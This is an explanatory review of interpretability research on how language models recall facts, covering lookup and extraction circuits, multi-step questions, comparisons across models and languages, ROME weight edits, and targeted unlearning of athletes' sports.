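The text after a name affects which layers an attribute can be read from. For sentences such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", Hernandez and colleagues' map could recover the sport from GPT-J's representation of the name's last token between about layers 7 and 17, but its accuracy collapsed after that. When they removed the words for the relation, leaving examples such as "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis", the map's accuracy kept improving in the later layers.

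Their explanation is that late layers at the name stop representing the athlete and start predicting the next word. In the full sentence that word is "plays", so the sport is no longer needed at that position. In the short version the next word is the sport, and because the prompt ends with the name, the model may not need to move the sport to another position. The lookup could be the same in both cases, but a researcher who had studied only the short prompts would probably have described extraction quite differently.

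Word order might matter too. The athlete prompts always put the name before the relation. In "The capital city of England is", the relation comes first, so the model could use it while processing "England". In sentences like this, the linear map can still read "London" from the last token of the entity, so the lookup doesn't require the name to come first. A stricter test would put the same athletes into both orders ("Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "The sport that Michael Jordan plays is") and compare which layers and heads matter. Rohweder and colleagues cite 2026 work by Valer and colleagues in which the linearity of a relation varied with its phrasing, which is a reason to expect at least some differences.

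Swapping the entity and the attribute is a bigger change. Models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues argue that one-way recall circuits partly explain this. Training on a sentence about Michael Jordan and basketball strengthens a lookup that starts from his name, but not one that starts from "basketball" and has to produce a name of several tokens. They call their evidence for this explanation indirect, but the three-step account seems to predict the failure.

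Context that contradicts a fact mainly affects what happens after the lookup. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. They used only facts that GPT-J otherwise got right. The true answer was the model's top prediction just 2% of the time. When they applied the linear map to the last mention of the entity, the true answer came first 54% of the time and was in the top three 71%. The results were similar when the prompt stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it.

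So GPT-J often still retrieved "London" before outputting "Oslo". This fits Google DeepMind's finding that the early layers' processing of a name depends little on distant text, and it suggests that copying usually overrides recall at a later stage. The other 46% of cases don't show that the false statement erased the fact, because the map also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts.

### Names the model doesn't know

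The additive account also helps explain how models guess. If the model can get no information from a name, relation heads and MLP layers can still raise the scores of all sports, and one of them will score highest. These mechanisms act at the end of the prompt, which may be why guesses in Saynova and colleagues' tests depended mostly on late layers at that position.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when asked about the same unknown person in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

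They investigated the difference with attribution graphs. To build one, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million transcoder features, kept the original attention patterns, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. They then removed weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, not Claude itself, so they tested its main predictions by changing features in the original model.

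According to the graphs, the chat format activates features for "can't answer", and an unfamiliar name activates them further. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. However, activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it refuse to answer about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

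The model can also recognise a name without being able to recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. Recognising an entity and recalling a particular fact about it are therefore at least partly separate, which the three-step account doesn't make clear.

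*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides some evidence of how recognition affects extraction. It identified directions in a model's activations that mark unknown entities, and these directions reduced the extraction heads' attention to the name. This fits Google DeepMind's suspicion that an early MLP layer helps Pythia's extraction heads recognise athletes' names, although nobody has shown that the two findings involve the same mechanism.

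### Questions that need two facts

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two facts. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Researchers call Texas, the link between the two steps, the bridge entity.

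The graph contained both a two-step route and a more direct shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

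That swap is strong evidence that the model uses the bridge entity, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce "Sacramento". But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those successes. Grouping the features by hand could also make the explanation neater than the evidence supports. *ADAG* (2026) uses similar questions about capitals to test a pipeline that groups and describes the features automatically, which should make it practical to check many more cases.

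Even this success requires a change to the athlete account. The word "Texas" never appears in the prompt, so the model has no tokens to gather for the second lookup. It has to look up the capital using a representation it has just computed.

This may be one reason that two-step recall so often fails. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites analyses in which a model correctly retrieved the bridge entity but its higher layers often didn't use it. Suppose a model can look up facts about states only in its first ten layers, but doesn't identify Texas until layer 12. It then has the right bridge entity but no remaining layers that can look up facts about it. Consistent with this, several studies have improved answers to such questions by copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones. Timing probably isn't the whole problem, though, because Hochman and colleagues found that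 some deeper layers could also process a name well enough to recall a fact.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail multi-step questions when they know all the individual facts. Llama 3 8B got 41% of these questions wrong when they had two steps and 59% when they had four. GPT-J got 56% and 81% wrong.

To see the order in which the entities become readable, they also inserted activations from each question into a separate prompt and checked which entities the model then wrote about. For two-step questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at the last token of the named entity around layer 5 on average, and the answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 10, as we would expect if the model worked step by step. But for four-step questions, the final answer became readable around layer 4, before the first bridge entity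 at around layer 6.

Liu and colleagues infer that models recall many possible answers early and select among them later. For example, if a question ends by asking for a currency, "dollar" could become readable before the model has worked out which country the question is about, which resembles what relation heads do. The right answer could therefore appear early through a lucky association, and such cases are more likely to show up because the analysis covered only questions that the model answered correctly. However, the team's interventions suggest that these early signals influence the answer, especially in weaker models and on longer questions.

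Shortcuts of this kind make it hard to tell how well models combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) avoids most of them by putting all the facts in the prompt. Its simplest two-step test gives three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asks for a birth year. No model in the study reliably beat random guessing (33.3%), even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. The largest models had started to show an advantage, but 500 tokens of background text removed most of it. The test doesn't involve recall from weights, so it isn't evidence about the lookup, but it does show that combining two facts without writing down the intermediate step can be hard even when both facts are in the prompt.

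When models answer two-step questions correctly, attention seems to play a similar role to its role in simple recall. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes attention heads that carry a bridge entity into the final answer once the model has identified that entity. So far, two-step questions look like a partial exception, because models seem to reuse some of the same parts, but much less reliably and alongside other routes to the answer.

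### Which steps held up

| Change | Concatenation | Lookup | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different relation | Mostly not tested separately; some obscure names get confused with better-known ones | Holds for about half of the relations tested with a linear map; unclear for chief executives and parents | Holds in part; some heads extract facts that the prompt didn't ask for, and other components raise all answers of the right kind |
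| Different wording | Not tested separately | Seems to hold | Readable layers shift; reversing the fact probably needs another circuit |
| False statement in the prompt | Not tested separately | Often holds | Copying usually overrides the stored fact |
| Unknown name | Not tested separately | No stored facts to find | The model guesses, or declines to answer in a chat |
| Two-step question | Can apply to the named entity, but the bridge entity has no tokens to gather | The first lookup can succeed without the second | Holds in part, alongside shortcuts |
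| Three or four steps | Not tested separately | No clear step-by-step order | The answer can become readable before the bridge entities |

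## Testing the account on other models and languages

Most of the evidence on other facts and prompts comes from studying one model at a time. Comparing models adds the difficulty of deciding what counts as the same mechanism in two different models.

### Five ways to match mechanisms

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott treats each trained model as one sample from a population of possible models, which differ in architecture, initial weights and training data. Trott proposes five ways in which part of one model can correspond to part of another. Each suggests a different claim about the athlete circuit that someone could test elsewhere:

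| Kind of correspondence | Example from the athlete circuit |
|---|---|
| Function | Some attention heads copy the sport from the name's last token to the end of the prompt |
| Position | The lookup is mostly complete about a fifth of the way through the layers |
| Development | The heads that gather a name's tokens appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relation to other parts | The main extraction head also writes the sport back at the name's last token, where later heads read it |
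| Configuration | First names and last names occupy particular regions of the model's internal space |

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary, since two models can do the same job in different places. Position can also mean either layer number or relative depth. Layer 6 is the seventh of Pythia's 32 layers, and the same relative depth in GPT-2 XL would be the tenth or eleventh of 48.

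Configuration is the least likely to match exactly across models. Suppose one model represents basketball as (1, 0) and baseball as (0, 1), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second arrangement is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the sports are equally easy to tell apart in both. But a probe from the first model would label the second model's basketball players as baseball players. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which examines small transformers up to Pythia-70M, argues that models trained from different random starts learn the same features, but rotated relative to each other. If so, there is no reason to expect the probe that Google DeepMind built from L16H20's weights to work in another model, even one with an identical circuit.

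Researchers also can't sample models at random. Developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, so a mechanism that appears in every available model may be missing from the next one.

### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott tested two of the five, development and position, on one of the simplest components, an attention head that attends from each token to the one before it. A head like this could carry "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so it is relevant to token concatenation, although the test didn't involve names or facts. For each head, Trott calculated

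R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. If the second, third and fourth tokens of a four-token sentence give their predecessors weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

The experiment covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random starts for each. In all of them, a strong previous-token head appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens of text. The curves of each model's highest head score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores in larger models.

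The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their relative depth varied considerably between model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern in Pythia-14M for heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly across random starts, but the layer with the key heads varied.

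The correlations slightly overstate how closely the timing matches, because any two curves that rise once at about the same point and then level off will correlate strongly. The models also had the same training data, so this is an easy test of generality. Still, the comparison suggests that a second Pythia 2.8B, trained from a different random start, could have the athlete circuit in different layers.

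### What depends on Pythia's design

Google DeepMind could treat Pythia's MLP layer 0 as a second table of token embeddings only because attention and the MLP run in parallel. In GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, attention runs first and the MLP receives its output. With attention weights frozen, the input to the first MLP at "Jordan" would be roughly

e(Jordan) + A₀ e(Michael)

where e is a token's embedding and A₀ is the combined map of the heads in layer 0. The MLP can respond to this combination straight away, so its output isn't generally a sum of one part for each name. The lookup could therefore begin a layer before it can in Pythia. To reduce token concatenation to a sum in one of these models, a researcher would have to remove or simplify the first MLP layer as well as the second.

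The clear boundary between gathering a name and looking it up is therefore partly a feature of Pythia. The broader three-step account applies beyond Pythia, because Geva and colleagues found similar results in GPT-2 XL, which runs its attention and MLP layers in sequence, and in GPT-J, which runs them in parallel.

Vocabulary size could matter too. GPT-2 XL has 50,257 tokens and Qwen 2.5 has about 152,000. A larger vocabulary can include more names as single tokens, which would leave less for the concatenation step to do.

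### Whether Qwen recalls facts differently

Choe and colleagues made the most direct comparison between model families and found that early attention plays an unusual role in Qwen. They tested 17 models with between 124 million and 14 billion weights, using 100 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. Eight of the models were either Qwen models or distilled DeepSeek models, which started from Qwen's weights and were trained to imitate a larger DeepSeek model. Most of the others were GPT-2 or LLaMA models, so the 17 are far from independent samples.

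The first test was causal tracing at the last token of the name. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect. In Qwen models and DeepSeek's Qwen-based models, restoring early attention also had a large effect. DeepSeek's LLaMA-based model didn't show this attention effect, so the pattern seems to come from the original model's weights and survive distillation.

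Their second experiment seemed to contradict the first. They restored the vector at the last name token, then held either attention or the MLP at its corrupted values, an intervention they call severing. They did this in the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated, and measured how much of the restoration's benefit disappeared:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
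| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLP matters much more than attention in all four models, and Qwen looks very similar to LLaMA.

Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention because information can take other routes. So they adapted Geva and colleagues' test, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last token of the entity's name and measuring what share of the top 50 tokens at that position were still related to the entity. In Qwen, zeroing early attention reduced this share substantially, which they take as evidence that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers.

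All three results also make sense if early attention supplies the name and the MLP looks up the fact. Suppose noise has garbled "Michael Jordan". An early head's clean output at "Jordan" contains a usable copy of the name, so restoring it lets later MLP layers find the sport, even if the head holds no information about sport. Severing the MLP then stops the lookup, but severing attention does little because the restored vector already contains the name. Zeroing early attention from the start keeps "Michael" from reaching "Jordan", so the model can't look up the right person. Google DeepMind saw something similar in Pythia, where accuracy collapsed without attention in layer 0 or layer 1.

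Choe and colleagues also repeated the tracing with entities whose names were single tokens, and early attention still had a larger effect in Qwen than in GPT models. Gathering information from the rest of the name can't alone explain this difference, because these names had no other tokens. The result doesn't prove that attention stores the fact, since a head can also attend to its own position and add a second copy of the token there.

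Part of the difference may arise because Choe and colleagues measured effects in probability rather than logits. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two measures in EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, and found that probability exaggerated the role of attention at the last name token relative to MLP layers at the end of the prompt. The comparison that matters for Qwen is slightly different, but this result is a good reason to repeat the tracing with logits.

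In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) independently traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the MLP carried most of the early effect at the last name token, with a smaller contribution from early attention. LLaMA-3-8B didn't show this attention contribution. Qwen therefore probably uses early attention unusually, but the claim that it stores facts mainly there has much weaker support. Hochman and colleagues found that recall paths skip layers more often in Qwen than in LLaMA, which also suggests a real difference between the families.

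Nobody has explained the difference. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently separated the two groups. Some models also don't fit neatly into either group. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also contributed. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, tracing showed no clear role for early attention, but zeroing it had a large effect. DeepSeek's 7B Qwen-based model gave inconsistent results.

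### Depth and training method

Even among models where early MLP layers matter, the exact layers differ. The effect Meng and colleagues measured peaked at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. *Moir* (2026) reports a peak at layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, which is much earlier relative to the model's depth. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) finds that the effects of severing the MLP and severing attention in Gemma-2-2B differ most in layers 3 to 10.

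Small differences in depth between models don't mean much, because the prompt's wording can also change the depth. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts, and the peak was at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt. Comparing models therefore requires using the same prompts and averaging over many of them.

Park and Jo also tested a much larger change in training. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, instead of always predicting the next token. In such a model, "Michael" can receive information from "Jordan", so the whole name is available before its last token. The early effect still peaked in MLP layers at the name's last token, both in LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch, and in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights.

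The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. For facts to which LLaDA and LLaMA gave similar probabilities, LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, so recall in LLaDA seems to involve more layers and positions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that restoring attention in LLaDA's layer 0 and MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered as much as restoring the whole early block, but neither part was enough alone. This closely resembles token concatenation followed by lookup.

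The athlete study included only athletes whose sport Pythia gave with high probability, so its findings might not apply to less confident recall. Park and Jo's results also help address this worry. They divided each model's facts into three groups by confidence and found that the effect was strongest in the most confident group but peaked in the same region in all three. Less confident recall may happen in the same place but be harder to detect.

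### How recall forms during training

Models seem to develop the machinery for recall before they know many facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) studied models learning facts about individual people and found a plateau during which recall barely improved. The researchers saved a model at various points in training, then trained a new model from scratch using the saved model's attention patterns. They concluded from this experiment, and from changes in how much the model attended to names, that the attention circuit for extracting facts forms during the plateau. This order makes sense, since a fact in the MLP layers is of little use until attention can carry it to the answer.

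Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested recall of 160 facts in a full-sized model, OLMo-7B, at 40 points in training and again in the finished model. Accuracy reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens for a group of relations whose answers were mostly places but also included athletes' sports, and after about 293 billion for relations whose answers were people's names. By about then, the right name was usually among the model's top ten predictions even when it wasn't first. The researchers suggest that names are harder because there are many more prominent people than prominent places to choose from. Hernandez and colleagues' linear map also worked worst on names.

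To find the components involved, they traced back from each output token and kept only connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then classified attention heads by how widely each was active, from general heads that helped with many tokens to heads that helped only with particular answers. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The most specialised heads changed the most, with an overlap of only 0.2 between the last intermediate snapshot and the finished model, where 1 would mean identical sets. MLP layers kept their roles for longer.

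This doesn't show that the model's facts keep moving from one head to another. The last intermediate snapshot came after 838 billion tokens, and the finished model was trained on more than three times as much text, so there was plenty of time for change. The categories are also fairly loose. A head counted as specialised in a relation if it was active for just over 10% of that relation's answers, so with 12 athletes and one-token answers, two athletes would be enough.

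The stability of MLP layers is even harder to interpret. Hakimi and colleagues used a much higher threshold for these layers and treated each one as a single component. They acknowledge that both choices could make MLP layers look more general. A layer could remain active throughout training while the facts in its neurons changed completely.

The study probably also began too late to see the first step form. Its earliest snapshot came after 20 billion tokens, and Trott's previous-token heads appeared after about 2 billion. Repeating the study on Pythia would be hard, even though those models have many saved snapshots, because the tracing method doesn't work when attention and the MLP run in parallel, as they do in Pythia.

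### Recall in other languages

A multilingual model could store a fact once and use it in every language, or learn it separately in each. Fierro and colleagues tested this in EuroLLM and XGLM, which predict the next token, and mT5, which processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another. They used English and ten other languages, leaving out languages in which a model recalled too few facts. EuroLLM and mT5 had the early MLP effect at the last token of the name, with similar patterns across languages. XGLM didn't have it even in English, so that difference comes from the model rather than the language.

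Their most informative experiment moved the vector at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. For example, the vector from "France's capital is" could be inserted into "La capital de Alemania es", Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". If the vector already held the answer, the model would produce "Paris". If it held only the relation and the output language, the model would combine them with Germany and produce the English "Berlin". At certain layers, the models often gave this second kind of answer.

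A similar experiment separated the relation from the language. The Spanish prompt asked for the official language of France. When the researchers inserted the English vector at middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered with the capital in Spanish, such as "París". The vector had supplied the relation, but the prompt still determined the output language. In these two models, the final token therefore receives the relation first, then the output language, and then the attribute. In mT5, the relation and language arrive at about the same time.

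These swaps are good evidence that the models represent entities similarly across languages, because an instruction from an English prompt can extract the right attribute from a Spanish name. Yona and colleagues also found that names for Paris in several languages shared a neuron, which supports the same conclusion. Extraction varies more between languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention layers produced most of the English answers, but late MLP layers produced most of the answers in most other languages.

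The experiments used only facts that the models recalled correctly, so they reveal little about why recall fails. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines failures in Llama 3.2 3B, using 2,862 facts in six languages. When the model answered Japanese prompts correctly, the English answer was typically its top prediction at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers. The model was right on 21.3% of prompts. In about a fifth of the errors, it reached the right English answer but failed to convert it. In the rest, the right English answer was never its top prediction.

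To test the conversion step, Lu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations when translating a word and when recalling a fact. Adding this difference at layer 21 raised the share of correct English answers the model successfully converted from 39.6% to 67.7%. The model could evidently translate many of these answers but didn't fully use that ability during recall.

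Not every model recalls facts by way of English. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaMA2, whose training text was 89.7% English, with BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English. When the researchers read the middle and upper layers as predictions on Chinese prompts, LLaMA2's layers produced mostly English words, while BLOOM's produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages. In both models, the vectors for the same fact in two languages stayed similar until late layers, even after vectors for different facts had diverged. A stage shared across languages therefore seems to be more common among models than one that resembles English. Reading the layers as words may also exaggerate the resemblance to English, because even a representation that belongs to no language will be closest to some word.

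Attention may vary more between languages than the lookup does. For two-step questions, *Bridge Routing Heads* found that patching MLP layers had nearly identical effects across 20 language pairs, while the effects of patching attention differed. But not all MLP layers can be language-neutral, because Lu and colleagues found that the late ones do most of the conversion from English.

Even if languages share a lookup, a name in one of them also might not reach it. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models recalled more facts in other languages when the prompt included the entity's English name, as in "フランス (France)". The relation and the requested language stayed the same, so the improvement suggests that some failures occur when the model identifies the entity. How often a fact appears in the training text probably matters too. *Tracing Multilingual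 Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall more frequent facts better in a given language, with nearly perfect recall in Russian for facts that appeared more than 1,000 times. A model might therefore recall Michael Jordan's sport from his English name but not his Japanese one, even though it has stored the fact.

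## Using edits to test where facts are stored

Most experiments on recall change a model's activations for one run, not its weights. Editing the weights tests storage more directly. If a model stores a fact in a particular component, changing that component should change the model's answer however the question is phrased, change every conclusion that depends on the fact, and leave other facts largely unchanged. Edits often pass the easier parts of this test, but it is surprisingly hard to tell from a successful edit where the model had stored the original fact.

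### How ROME edits a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They treat the layer's output weights, W, as a memory. The key, k, is the list of neuron activations at the last token of a name, and the value is the vector Wk that the layer then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

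1. Find the key. Run the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts and average the neuron activations at the name's last token. The average is k*.

2. Find the value. Search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

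3. Change the weights so that the key retrieves the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly pairs of neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if the two keys have little in common. If C were the identity matrix and k* had length 1, a name whose key had a dot product of 0.1 with k* would receive a tenth of the correction.

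Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures how often the old answer is still more probable than the new one for similar entities for which the old answer is true, such as other buildings in Seattle.

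| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME changed the fact across different wordings and did little damage to facts about similar entities. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, for example, the model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. However, volunteers found the text less fluent than text from a more cautious form of fine-tuning. Each edit also worked in only one direction, so after editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle," it would take a second edit to change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle."

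Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the name and the 18th layer, close to where the causal tracing effect had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit at one layer can't show that the original fact was stored there.

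### Whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact helps predict where to edit it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, many of which seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and similar methods usually edit. They then inserted a false answer for each fact at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score, which measures how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved. For example, an edit that raises this probability from 20% to 90% achieves 70 of the possible 80 percentage points, a score of 87.5%.

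If tracing shows where to edit, the rewrite score should be higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's rewrite scores averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing was also a poor predictor with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with other editing methods and in GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, where knowing the location should help most. Across all their combinations of task and method, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most on an artificial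 task built to resemble tracing, in which they trained the model to give the right answer when noise had obscured the name.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, but that this need not be the best place to change the model's output. They don't conclude that the method is wrong.

### Why edits work in so many layers

ROME worked in almost every layer. The simplest explanation for the mismatch, that causal tracing identifies the wrong layers, doesn't account for this, because edits should then work well in the right layers and badly elsewhere. Causal tracing may still identify the wrong layers for some facts.

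Another explanation is that an edit adds a new fact strongly enough to outweigh the original. Suppose five layers each add 2 points to "basketball" for some athlete, and an edit makes one of them add 15 points to "baseball" instead. The model now answers "baseball", which scores 15 to basketball's 8, although four layers still support the old answer. The edit would also have worked in any of those four layers, or in a sixth that stored nothing about the athlete.

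ROME's edits affect a model's output much more strongly than its original facts do. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing and the false answers 87% afterwards. The edited layer's contribution to the answer's score was 35 times its normal size. They then trained a mask that zeroes the same small set of positions in an edited matrix, whichever fact was edited. On edits it hadn't seen, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 68–82% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the edits came from ROME or from MEMIT, a related method that edits several layers. With a mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

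Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits hijack attention in later layers, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. Their measurements show that later attention layers contribute more to the new answer, but this could happen without any change in where the heads attend. A head that attends to the same token as before will write a larger output if the signal there is 35 times stronger.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed ROME edits without knowing which fact had changed. They split the edited matrix into components and removed the strongest few. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

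These reversals follow partly from arithmetic, so they don't prove that the old fact survived the edit. ROME adds an update to the original matrix, so subtracting the update restores the original model exactly, however the edit worked. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component had a similarity of 0.98 to the update, so removing it nearly subtracted the update. The reversals are good evidence that an edit is large and simple compared with the matrix it was added to, but much weaker evidence about what the other layers still contributed while the edit was in place.

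An intervention can even work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed for activation patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first depends on the athlete's sport, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would produce "basketball" if it were 1. Michael Jordan's activation is (1, 0) and George Brett's is (−1, 0). If a researcher replaces only the part of Brett's activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the same part of Jordan's, Brett's activation becomes (0, 1) and the model answers "basketball". The model normally gets its answer from somewhere else, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that it stores the sport along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues connect this effect to rank-one edits and offer it as an explanation for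 the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found.

Hochman and colleagues propose a third explanation, that an edit may succeed at any stage needed for recall, wherever the fact is stored. They base this on their finding that several layers have to process a name before the model can recall a fact, but they didn't test it with edits. It could explain why changing an early layer alters a fact that later layers supply, but it explains late edits less well. In their two models, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 or layer 8 on average, whereas ROME still worked at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J. This comparison is between different models, but a stronger signal for the edited fact seems a more natural explanation for edits that deep.

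An edit's layer matters more when the test is harder. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME at several layers of GPT-J and then rephrased the question. For one set of facts, the model gave the new answer 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5 and only 31.7% after an edit at layer 20. They suspect that later edits often fail to trigger because a name's key varies more with the wording in later layers. Loudness may therefore explain why an edit works at all, while the edit's layer affects how well it works when the question is reworded.

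### Removing athletes' sports

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct practical test of the athlete study. They used Google DeepMind's account of the lookup to decide which weights to change in three newer models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Probes for an athlete's sport improved sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup. The match with Pythia wasn't perfect, because some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how well probes could identify the sport.

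Guo and colleagues then trained only these MLPs to forget or change certain athletes' sports, while training them to preserve the other athletes' sports and to keep predicting ordinary text. They compared this with training components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a fast approximation of activation patching) or at random, and with training all the MLP layers or the whole model. In one task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The multiple-choice version offered four sports, so guessing would score 25%.

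| Weights trained | Still answers "basketball", original prompt | Still picks basketball, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching produced a model that never answered "basketball" to the original prompt but usually picked it from a list. Training the lookup MLPs removed the answer in both formats. This worked much better than the two tracing methods, but training the whole model did nearly as well and reduced general knowledge only slightly more (59.5% on a standard exam, compared with 61.3%). Random selection barely removed anything even on the original prompt, so it isn't a very informative baseline.

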